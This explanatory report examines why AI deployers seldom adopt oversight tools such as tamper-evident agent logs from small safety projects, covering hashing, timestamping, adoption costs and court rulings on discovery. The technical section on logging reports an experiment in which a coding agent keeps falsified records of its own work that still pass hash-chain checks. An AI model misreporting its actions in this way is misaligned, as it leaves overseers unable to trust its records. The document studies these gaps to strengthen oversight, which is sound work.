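# Why companies that deploy AI rarely adopt oversight tools from small safety projects

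## Deployers, oversight tools and the projects that build them

An AI oversight tool is software or a service that records, monitors, tests or audits what an AI system does. Many oversee AI agents, systems that send emails, change files and run code with little human supervision. Large technology companies sell some of these tools. Others come from small safety projects: solo developers, nonprofits and young companies whose main aim is to make AI safer. The organisations that could use the tools are deployers, meaning anyone who runs an AI system in their own work or offers one to customers. Few deployers adopt a tool from a small safety project they have no tie to, and people who follow the field disagree about why.

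VERITAS, built by an independent developer named Tutankhamun Castillo El-Bey, is one example. It issues a receipt for each action an agent takes, and anyone can detect if the receipt is later changed. El-Bey argued that this was needed because people who oversee agents now have to trust the deployer's own logs, which the deployer can keep private, edit or delete. In 2026 El-Bey applied for funding on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. El-Bey had already built much of the software, alone and without outside money, and had published ten free code repositories with more than 660 passing tests, a formal specification and a checker that runs in a web browser.

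The minimum request was $25,000, enough for three months of work on the agent-tracking code and an auditing tool for outsiders. Each further $25,000 would add three months, up to $100,000 for the year. The second $25,000 would pay for connecting VERITAS to a live agent run by someone else. The rest would cover two benchmarks, an independent security audit and a second outside connection. Of the full sum, $60,000 would be El-Bey's pay and $28,000 would go to a specialist engineer and the security auditor.

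VERITAS had no paying users. El-Bey named the live connection as the project's biggest risk because another company would have to adopt "an unproven tool from an unknown developer". If no company came forward in time, El-Bey would set up a "reference operator", an agent that El-Bey ran personally, and demonstrate the checking on it. This fallback was described in the application as "a weaker proof point". El-Bey's profile on the site listed the project as awaiting an administrator's approval.

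El-Bey volunteered all of this. The application also disclosed that its author had no research record, was not a career cryptographer and had written the code with heavy help from an AI model. The budget included money to address the last two weaknesses, but it could not supply the missing outside user, because whether to use the software was someone else's decision. This candour makes the case useful because it separates whether the software works from whether anyone else will run it.

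An independent deployer has no ownership, funding or staff tie to the tool's builder. In a third-party deployment, an independent deployer uses the tool on its own system. El-Bey hoped for this at the second step, with a builder-run demonstration as the fallback. In a builder-run demonstration, the builder also runs the AI system under oversight, which can show that the software works when its builder uses it. Adoption is a stricter standard than either. It means continued use on real work by an independent deployer, so downloads, trials and expressions of interest do not count.

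### How a tool makes a tamper-evident record

If a firm's agent emails a document to an outside lawyer, the tool first writes an entry with the recipient, the attachment, the time and any approval. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system much like VERITAS whose entries have eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the safety rules that applied, the command that ran and what changed as a result.

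Next the tool computes a hash of the entry. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. According to NIST, the US standards agency, any change to the text will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. The tool then links the entries into a chain by feeding each fingerprint into the next:

h(i) = H( entry(i) + h(i−1) )

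Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of the i-th entry, and the plus sign means joining the two texts end to end. If someone alters the fifth entry, the fifth fingerprint changes, and so does every one after it. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian released a small free library that does this in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The first entry has no preceding fingerprint, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

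The tool can also sign its entries with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* gives these as the two functions of a signature.

A deployer that holds both the log and the signing key can get around the chain and the signature. It could delete an awkward entry, recompute all the later fingerprints and sign everything again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that outsiders still have to trust the deployer when the log is kept inside the deployer's own systems. The remedy is a public timestamp, a fingerprint that the tool publishes where the deployer cannot edit it. VERITAS publishes its fingerprints on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with copies on computers around the world. El-Bey said the idea is older than VERITAS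 and named the free service OpenTimestamps as an earlier example.

Peter Todd, who developed that service, explained how to do this cheaply when he announced it. The software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. Only the root goes into Bitcoin, so 10,000 files can share one transaction. Bitcoin's timestamps are very likely right to within two or three hours. The proof for each file is the list of hashing steps that lead from it to the root. An auditor who later receives an entry repeats the steps and compares the result with the public root, and the two will not match if the deployer has since rewritten the log.

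All this takes little time, storage or money to run. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of 48 microseconds per entry and 512 bytes of extra storage, and put the price of publishing the roots for 100,000 entries at $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, another blockchain. In their tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, as well as every attempt to show different histories to different people. Any large expense for a deployer would therefore come from staff time and the possible consequences of keeping the records.

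A timestamp proves only that a text existed by a certain date, not that the text is true or that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not attempt to ensure completeness. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this gap by making aider, a coding agent, keep false records of its own work. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. Its hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

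Comparing an agent's own record with one kept independently can expose many alterations and omissions. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the traffic between agent and model and compared it with the agent's record. In one set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar teaching example, in which an agent's signed log lists three outgoing emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway shows four.

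El-Bey promised that outsiders would be able to verify an agent's history with "no cooperation from the operator". That may be true of checking a receipt that is already public, but producing one requires the deployer to install the recorder and route the agent's actions through it. Somebody also has to supply the entries, because the blockchain holds only their fingerprints. Deployers don't get such a record by default. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

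VERITAS is one of several projects with this aim. In August 2026, a developer at ScopeBlind published a draft format for signed receipts that record whether an agent had permission to use a tool (Farley, 2026, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*). ScopeBlind, also known as Veritas Acta, is separate from El-Bey's VERITAS.

### Monitors, log analysis and outside audits

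Records of this kind help after something has gone wrong, whereas a live monitor can block an action or alert a person before the damage occurs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats real-time monitoring as a separate measure from activity logs because a monitor examines an agent's actions as they happen. It will also make mistakes, and staff have to spend time on each harmless action it flags. Large cloud and software suppliers also sell monitors, so small projects face competition.

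Log analysis means searching the long transcripts that agents produce for patterns. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, offers a tool for this called Docent. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, teams run it after an evaluation to find out which failures drove the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, offers a similar tool for free. Its guide, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, explains that transcripts can reveal why an agent failed as well as how often. The team that ran the agent usually runs the analysis too, and can keep the findings to itself.

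In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an outside audit of a company that builds the most advanced models as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Deployers, like developers, need independent scrutiny, meaning examination by someone whose findings the company cannot edit or withhold. Current practice often falls short of that. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers give assessors access to non-public material, they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

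Oversight tools differ greatly in how much they expose a deployer to outside scrutiny, and this affects adoption. A firm can run a live monitor for years without anyone outside learning what it caught. If it issues receipts that any outsider can check, or undergoes an audit with a public report, it gives up some control over what outsiders learn, and many small safety projects design their tools for that purpose.

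### The parties

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a retail bank whose chat assistant answers customers' questions about mortgages. The company that trained the underlying model is the model developer. The bank is the deployer because it adapted the model, connected it to its list of products and made it available to customers. One organisation can fill both roles but often does not. Chan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which deploys models built by OpenAI in its products. A tool builder would supply the software that records or monitors the bank's assistant, and an auditor would examine the results.

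The affected public is everyone who bears the consequences. In the bank's case, this includes a customer who follows the assistant's advice and then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit their income. To find out what happened, investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what instructions it ran on and who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

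A reliable record would help the customer and the auditor a great deal, but the bank decides whether to keep one, based on its own gains and losses. It considers the customer's loss only to the extent that that loss leads to compensation, fines or lost business for the bank.

### When adoption pays

A simple inequality, the adoption condition, sets out that calculation. A deployer gains by adopting a tool if

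q × B + S > K + R + E + V

The table explains the terms and gives figures for an invented deployer in its first year of using a tool.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | The chance the deployer gives the tool of working in its hands | 0.25 or 0.6 |
| B | The yearly loss that a working tool would prevent | $400,000 |
| S | Gains in sales, insurance or compliance | $0 |
| K | The cost of integrating the tool | $60,000 |
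| R | Running costs, including staff time | $100,000 |
| E | Added legal exposure | $50,000 |
| V | The cost of what outsiders may learn | $40,000 |

In the first case, a deployer doubts the tool and sets q at 0.25. The expected benefit is 0.25 × $400,000, or $100,000. Integration and running costs alone are $160,000, so the tool isn't worth adopting even before the deployer considers legal issues or publicity.

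If q is 0.6, the expected benefit rises to $240,000 but total costs are $250,000, so the deployer would expect to lose $10,000 by adopting the tool. The deployer would come out $40,000 ahead without the legal exposure E, or $30,000 ahead without the disclosure cost V. An insurance discount of a little over $10,000, which would count under S, would also make adoption worthwhile.

The value of q is the deployer's own estimate. El-Bey may think 660 passing tests justify a high figure, but a bank that has never heard of VERITAS will start from a lower one. The result also depends on how many years the deployer plans for, because it pays K only once. If the other terms recur each year, a firm that sets q at 0.6 and plans two years ahead would have a net gain of $40,000. A firm that doubts whether a solo developer will still maintain the tool in the second year has reason not to count that year.

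The common explanations for low adoption each stress a different part of the condition. Some people point to E, arguing that monitoring records could become evidence against the deployer that keeps them. Others blame K and R, the expense of installing a tool and dealing with what it flags. More suspicious observers point to V and argue that deployers prefer outsiders not to know. Still others think small projects have yet to earn buyers' trust, which is a claim about q. Laws, insurers and customers affect the condition mainly through S, although a law that raises the penalty for an incident also raises B.

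These explanations can all be partly true, but their relative importance depends on q. With the example's figures, a deployer with no legal exposure and no disclosure cost would adopt once q passed 0.4. With both costs, q has to pass 0.625. Between those two values, E and V determine whether it adopts. Below 0.4 they make no difference, so a legal reform that removed both would not lead deployers like this one to adopt.

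Even a tool that would pay for itself has to beat the deployer's best alternative, which might be a log the firm's own engineers write or a monitoring feature from a supplier it already pays. If the supplier's feature would leave the firm $50,000 better off and a small project's tool would leave it $40,000 better off, the firm won't use the small project's tool.

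## How rare adoption is, and how far it can be measured

"Rare adoption" could mean that few tools are ever used by an independent deployer, or that few deployers use any such tool. If 100 small projects each had one company using their software, every tool would be in use, but at most 100 of the many thousands of AI deployers would be using one. A survey of randomly chosen deployers would measure how many use such tools. Developers' disclosures, builders' own accounts and documented cases of use give a rougher estimate.

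### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 AI agents, chosen from 95 candidates found with AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming, and to be prominent by at least one measure, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirteen of the 30 automate work inside businesses, 12 are chat applications and five operate a browser or a device.

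The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%, compared with 17% of all fields. Among the business agents, 66% of the safety fields were blank. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model. That makes four agents, though one of the paper's case studies gives the number as two. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three agents and no information about it for 23.

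A developer may have done work that its blank entries don't show. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four gave substantive comments. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, hired an outside firm to try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results, so outsiders cannot assess the testing.

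These figures also describe what developers publish about their products, whereas adoption depends on what deployers install around them. Seven of the 13 business agents came with optional guardrails (filters that block harmful inputs or actions), which customers had to set up themselves. The index doesn't cover how many customers did so, or how many bought a tool elsewhere. The 135 blanks are good evidence that developers disclose little about safety, but only weak evidence about what deployers install.

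### What users and builders report

A reviewer for Terminal Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line tasks, read large numbers of agent transcripts and found an "ever-growing graveyard" of tools for analysing them. Every so often someone would share a new tool in the project's chat group, and then interest would fade. The reviewer believes that the need is real but that nobody has yet put enough work into a good product.

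This account is first-hand, and the people who lost interest had transcripts to analyse. They also had little to fear from what a tool might find, since a failed benchmark run rarely leads to a lawsuit or a scandal. E and V in the adoption condition were probably close to zero, which suggests that the tools were not good enough or took too much effort to use. But the reviewer gave no count, named no tools and was arguing for commercial products at the time, and benchmark reviewers are not typical deployers. The account makes it plausible that many tools go unused but gives no estimate of the share.

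Funding applications give more detail. Manifund asks applicants about their track record and the most likely causes of failure, so applicants with outside users have good reason to mention them. The table below covers eight applications from 2026, hand-picked from a larger pool, for tools that record, monitor or check AI systems. It leaves out VERITAS. In June 2026 Manifund's AI governance page also listed a safety score for agents, a way to prove which person approved an agent's action, and several general "governance layers".

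Three of the eight keep signed records of what AI systems do: the VAOL ledger by Ogulcan Aydogan, Mousseau's *guardian-agent* (2026) and Moro's *Tessorium* (2026). Two others apply the same idea to test results. *PRML* (2026), from the Estonian company Falsify, lets outsiders check that a tester set the pass mark before the test, and Gruszka's *proofbundle* (2026) lets them check whether anyone has altered a reported result. The other three are designed to catch agents that get stuck in loops while running: Kwon's *ClevAgent*, Mahalingam's *MartinLoop* and Spradling's *Auditable Control Interventions for Stabilizing Black Box AI Systems*.

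| Project | What exists | Sought | Outside use reported | What the applicant promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aydogan | Audit ledger with 29 releases, and two related tools | $80,000 | None | Outside security audit, published test results |
| *guardian-agent* | Supervisor that logs agents' actions and can stop them | $25,000–40,000 | None; runs on the builder's own platform | Python version, public scorecard |
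| *Tessorium* | Identity checks, emergency stop and audit trail | $10,000–50,000 | None | Three companies as design partners |
| *PRML* | Timestamped record of test criteria | Up to $25,000 | Two pilot conversations, no paid pilot | Adoption test by February 2027 |
| *proofbundle* | Signed receipts for test results | $5,000–12,000 | Outside developers reproduced its checks; no deployer named | Outside security audit |
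| Kwon | Live monitor for loops, waste and unsafe behaviour | $5,000–25,000 | None named | Free version of core parts |
| Mahalingam | Budget caps, rollback and run records for coding agents | $25,000–60,000 | None | Benchmark, list of common failures |
| Spradling | Loop detector tested on a puzzle-solving program | $25,000–50,000 | None | Pilots with two or three partners |

None of the eight applicants names an independent deployer that uses the tool on real work. Kwon describes ClevAgent as "live in production" but names no customer, so the phrase could mean only that the service is online. The outside developers who worked with proofbundle confirmed that separately written software reaches the same verdicts. This is useful evidence about the format, but it doesn't show that any business relies on it.

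Several applicants expected trouble finding users. Kwon thought insufficient adoption was the most likely cause of failure. Mahalingam warned that developers might refuse another tool unless it was very easy to integrate, and Aydogan feared that the tools were too complex for most teams. Moro worried that companies would accept something worse because their existing supplier bundled it. None of the eight applicants listed deployers' legal exposure as a risk, though builders with no customers may not have heard customers' objections yet. PRML's developer did hear an objection from an assurance firm, which said its own assessment plan already fixed the criteria before testing.

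PRML's developer has also said publicly that the project will go into maintenance mode unless one of three things happens by February 1, 2027: an organisation requires a PRML receipt before it accepts an evaluation, a customer pays for work that uses PRML, or another testing framework builds it in as an optional feature. The developer originally set a deadline of December 1, 2026, with adoption by another framework as the only criterion, and disclosed both changes. An optional feature would not by itself amount to adoption, because users might never switch it on.

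Zero out of eight does not give a reliable rate. Projects with paying customers need donations less, so funding applications overrepresent projects without customers. Even a random sample of eight would be too small. If 31% of all such projects had an outside deployer, the chance of finding none in a random eight would still be about 5%, or (1 − 0.31)⁸, so a rate that high would be hard to rule out.

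The number of unused tools also depends on how easy they are to build. Moro built Tessorium's whole protocol, with more than 2,400 passing tests, in under a month of nights and weekends. If many people can do that, unused tools will pile up even as demand for oversight grows.

### Tools that outsiders use

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models, has users outside the institute. One is Equistamp, a profitable company that builds tests for AI safety organisations. Its 2025 funding application, *Operating Capital for AI Safety Evaluation Infrastructure*, describes Inspect as the main software its engineers specialise in. But Equistamp isn't independent of the institute, which is a client and had it fix bugs in Inspect. Equistamp's other named clients include a university lab and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They pay for this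 work because studying AI risks is their job, which is not true of most deployers. Docent, Transluce's log-analysis tool, has similar users.

HubSpot is closer to an ordinary deployer. According to Staufer and colleagues, it protects its Breeze agents with PurpleLlama, a free set of safety tools. This looks like full adoption, but PurpleLlama comes from Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, not from a small project. LLM Guard, a free filter for the inputs and outputs of language models, came from a start-up called Laiyer AI. According to Clauday's *Manifold Raises $8M Seed to Secure Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, it became the most widely adopted open-source tool of its kind, and the security company Protect AI later acquired it. That ranking deserves some caution because it appeared in coverage of the founders' next fundraising.

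Apollo Research is the clearest exception among small safety projects. It started with eight people in May 2023 and has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. It already had $2 million from other funders when donors on Manifund gave it another $335,000. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own models and employ many safety researchers, so their willingness to work with Apollo is weak evidence of what a bank or a retailer would do.

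Ordinary businesses do sometimes buy monitoring from young companies. Fortune (2026) profiled Runlayer, whose dashboard shows what each of a company's agents is doing, what data it touches and what it costs. One customer discovered that an agent stuck in a loop had spent the company's annual AI computing budget in a weekend. MartinLoop is free and aims to prevent this kind of overspending, yet Mahalingam reports no outside users. Its problem is therefore unlikely to be simply a lack of demand for what it does. Runlayer also gives employees approved access to AI tools with company data already connected, so it offers them something they want beyond monitoring.

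Inspect, PurpleLlama and LLM Guard are free, users can run them on their own machines, and they help with building and testing a product before anything has gone wrong. Most of the eight projects in the table are also free or plan to release free versions, and several are meant to help developers. They mainly lack backing. A government backs Inspect, Meta backs PurpleLlama, and large donors back Apollo. These few cases are not enough to show whether the backing itself reassures users or mainly pays for better software and more time to find customers.

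### Why the usual counts mislead

Builders often cite public counts as signs of adoption. A star on GitHub, the code-sharing site, is a bookmark that takes one click. Staufer and colleagues reasonably accepted 20,000 stars as a sign of public interest in an agent, but people can be interested in a tool they never run. Download counts include automated reinstallations, so a single team whose systems reinstall a package 20 times a day adds about 600 downloads a month. Joining a waiting list takes only an email address.

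Different signals can also point to different projects. *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026) tracked 116 open-source agent projects in five groups, including one for operations and safety. Frameworks and infrastructure showed strong signs of popularity, but agent applications attracted the most active contributors. Neither popularity nor contributor activity measures how many companies depend on a tool for real work.

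Interest from experts can be just as misleading. Abby, an independent researcher who has run 183,924 evaluations on 32 models, reported "real engagement" from people who build agent-governance software, including the architect of a Microsoft toolkit. They had discussed one of Abby's findings and, by Abby's account, agreed that their designs did not cover it, but none had started using Abby's tests.

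Private use, by contrast, leads to undercounting, so a list of publicly named users is a minimum. A company can install a free library without telling its builder, and security teams have good reason not to advertise their defences. Anyone can check a PRML or proofbundle receipt offline, so the builders may never know about the check.

A related practice does have a measured rate. *PRML* cites a documentation project called Evaluation Cards, which checked 635 benchmarks for a record that someone had fixed the test plan in advance and found none (0.0%). That rate covers what benchmark makers document but doesn't show what deployers use.

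### How confidently "rarely" can be said

Some companies don't yet have much to oversee. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used only AI assistants in production, four used agents for limited tasks such as code review, and one ran workflows with several agents. The researchers recruited through professional networks that favoured people familiar with AI, so the average company may be further behind. However, the 12 companies could also run agents outside software development.

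A McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. A company that is only experimenting needs an audit trail less than one whose agents deal with customers. This probably explains some of the low adoption so far, and will explain less as more companies put agents into production.

The eight applications don't show whether oversight tools do worse than other new business software, because they include no ordinary business software for comparison. A solo developer selling accounting software might struggle just as much to find a first customer. If so, the main obstacle would be that the supplier is unknown, and deployers' attitudes to oversight would matter less.

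It is fairly safe to say that companies rarely adopt tools like VERITAS, which one person builds to let outsiders check what an AI system did. The builders of these tools have strong reasons to name any independent deployer that uses them, and El-Bey and the eight applicants in the table named none. The claim is less certain for small safety projects in general, because Apollo Research has found major clients and other projects may have unknown users. The evidence doesn't support a percentage for either claim.

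## The view that monitoring records create legal liability

A company's lawyer might well advise against using a tool like VERITAS because its records could become evidence against the company. Suppose a monitor at the bank with the mortgage assistant flags a dozen conversations in which the assistant recommends loans that customers can't afford. An analyst marks the flags as a known problem, but the engineers have other priorities. Six weeks later, a customer who followed such advice loses money and sues for negligence. The customer's lawyers can use the log to prove that the bank knew about the problem, and for how long, rather than having to argue that it should have known. In many US states, a company that knowingly ignored a danger may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

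The customer's lawyers would get the log through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. The main exceptions are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The log of a monitor that runs every day for engineering reasons is unlikely to qualify for either. The bank also cannot delete the log once it expects a suit, because courts can penalise a company that destroys relevant evidence.

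False alarms add to the problem. If a monitor raises 1,000 flags a month and staff can review 600, the bank accumulates 400 unread warnings every month. Nearly all of them may be harmless, but the customer's lawyers need only one that came before the loss to argue that the bank had been warned.

A record is even harder to protect when an outsider holds it. A company can lose privilege over a confidential legal document by showing it to a third party, and the other side in a lawsuit can subpoena the tool's builder directly. ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology, describes a similar problem with AI shopping agents, whose prompts and action histories may be held by a company that is not part of the lawsuit. The entries in a VERITAS log can stay private, but its public fingerprints would reveal if a bank removed an entry before handing over the log.

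### What lawyers leave unwritten after a data breach

The best evidence that worries about liability change what companies write down comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how an attacker got in. The researchers reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that had ties to more than two major cyber insurers. They took notes instead of recording, because early participants disliked being recorded, and sent every participant a summary to check. They did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, and they acknowledge that interviews cannot show exactly how common a practice is.

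All 23 outside lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One warned of a client who makes only three of the nine fixes listed in a report, then suffers a breach that one of the other six would have stopped. The same lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also controlled who heard the findings, and some had technical staff leave a call as soon as they had supplied the facts.

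Many of the lawyers blamed court rulings, especially one against the bank Capital One. In 2019 a breach at the bank exposed the data of 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing, because the bank had failed to show that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it had shared the report with technical and management staff. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases ended in a written report before the ruling, and at most 25% did afterward.

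This made it harder for companies to learn from breaches. Without a report, a company could not easily check a year later whether it had fixed the weaknesses, and its IT staff had less to show when they asked managers for money. Some advice is also too detailed to give aloud, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses that one investigator mentioned. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's defences had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented. Insurers almost never received written findings, so it was difficult for them to work out which precautions prevent breaches.

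Oversight tools, however, do much of their recording before anything has gone wrong, and Schwarcz and colleagues found that legal risk had much less effect at that stage. Courts rarely protect security audits and tests done before a breach, and most of the lawyers knew this. Some softened alarming language, and one told a security firm to leave a damning assessment in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought that the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk and that few companies avoided it for fear of a lawsuit. This testing is the closest parallel to AI monitoring, so the finding counts against the claim that legal exposure stops companies from monitoring. It better supports the narrower claim that companies monitor but avoid written conclusions about what they find.

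The parallel with security testing may understate how much concern about liability deters companies from monitoring AI. A breach usually hurts the company that suffers it, so security testing has a large B in the adoption condition. When an AI system gives a customer bad advice, more of the loss falls on the customer, so the deployer has less to gain from preventing it. Security testing is also a long-established practice, while most deployers have little experience with AI oversight tools.

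Lawyers may also overestimate the risk. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and that few lawsuits reach discovery. They suggest that law firms specialising in breaches stress confidentiality partly because it keeps lawyers in charge of the response.

### Privilege rulings up to 2026

Courts still disagree about investigation reports. The table covers ten rulings, most of them discussed in Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) or Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*. All concern data breaches except FirstEnergy, a bribery case, and Gilbarco, an employment dispute.

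| Case | Year | Did the court protect the report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2015 | Yes | Lawyers ran a separate investigation alongside the ordinary one |
| Experian | 2017 | Yes | Investigators wrote the report for outside lawyers because of expected litigation |
| Premera | 2017 | No | Mandiant's work stayed the same after lawyers took over |
| Capital One | 2020 | No | The bank would have needed a similar report anyway |
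| Clark Hill | 2021 | No | The firm shared the report with IT staff and the FBI |
| Rutter's | 2021 | No | Litigation was not the primary motive |
| American Medical Collection Agency | 2023 | No | The company gave a shorter version to potential opponents |
| Samsung | 2024 | No | Samsung took part in the work and shared the analysis widely |
| FirstEnergy | 2025 | Yes | The company investigated because it expected legal action |
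| Gilbarco | 2026 | Yes | Company investigators prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation |

Companies have been most successful at protecting investigation reports from disclosure when lawyers ran a separate investigation with a lawsuit in mind and shared the results with only a small group. Debevoise, whose approach failed in the Capital One case, now advises clients to pay investigators from the legal budget and to leave repairs out of their assignment. Leaving out repairs protects the report but makes it less useful to the people who have to fix the system.

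FirstEnergy is the most important recent win for companies because it came from a federal appeals court. *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court protected two investigations even though the company also used the legal advice to make business decisions. The court also held that work-product protection survives disclosure to an outsider who is not an adversary, such as an auditor. In the Legal Intelligencer's article, lawyers who defend companies after breaches predict that this reasoning will help protect breach reports. But the ruling binds only the federal courts in four states, and customers who sue will cite the contrary cases.

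Even a generous reading of FirstEnergy would give little protection to an AI monitor's daily log, because a deployer keeps that log whether or not it expects a lawsuit. An earlier ruling against Premera, a health insurer, is a closer match. Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, before its breach, partly on the grounds that it had put lawyers in charge of them. Schwarcz and colleagues report that the court treated the audits as routine business and refused to protect them.

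### Disputes over AI tests and logs

Courts are applying the same rules to AI. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) advises companies that relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs are open to discovery like other electronic records. In the largest example, the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, this was a 1% sample that excluded deleted and temporary chats.

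The same litigation showed that keeping logs can itself become a burden. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs from then on. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) explains that the court later ended this broad requirement, and that companies need not preserve every piece of AI data indefinitely. The firm lists timestamps, request IDs and records of who had access to a tool among the things an opponent might request, and an oversight tool collects much the same information.

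In a lawsuit against Anthropic, music publishers planned to use their side's tests of its model, Claude, as evidence. In December 2025 the court ruled that the prompts began as protected legal work, but that the publishers could not present their successful tests and withhold the failures. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) explains that the publishers had to produce every prompt and output that their investigators and witnesses had used after the suit began. Prompts that lawyers wrote but no investigator or witness used stayed protected. A deployer that defended itself with selected test results could face the same demand for the rest.

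Two rulings from February 2026 often appear in legal advice about AI records, but both concern people's own chats with AI tools. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York let prosecutors read roughly 31 documents of a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude. Heppner had used Claude to work out a defence after learning that he was under investigation, and later shared the results with his lawyers. The judge held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats. The judge thought the purpose of the chats was perhaps a closer call. Because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, the test was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. The documents were not protected work product either, since no lawyer had asked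 for them.

The other ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026), went the opposite way. A magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Warner, a former employee, hand over records of how she had used ChatGPT in her lawsuit. She was representing herself, so her preparation counted as protected work product. The judge added that she had not forfeited this protection by using ChatGPT, because forfeiting it requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He also thought the request was irrelevant or, even if relevant, out of proportion to the needs of the case.

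Neither judge ruled on a deployer's monitoring logs. Heppner and Warner were both preparing for a legal fight, whereas most monitoring is routine, so a deployer would probably have a weaker claim to protection than either of them. A test that a company's lawyers order for a particular dispute might be an exception. The judge in Heppner suggested that the outcome could differ if a lawyer had directed the work, and the National Law Review notes that courts have not yet ruled on a company's use of its own AI system on its lawyers' instructions.

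Few such disputes have arisen so far. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026) says that discovery of AI evidence is not yet widespread in workplace cases, although lawyers on both sides are working out how to get it.

A regulator can also demand records without suing. On October 14, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify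 in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

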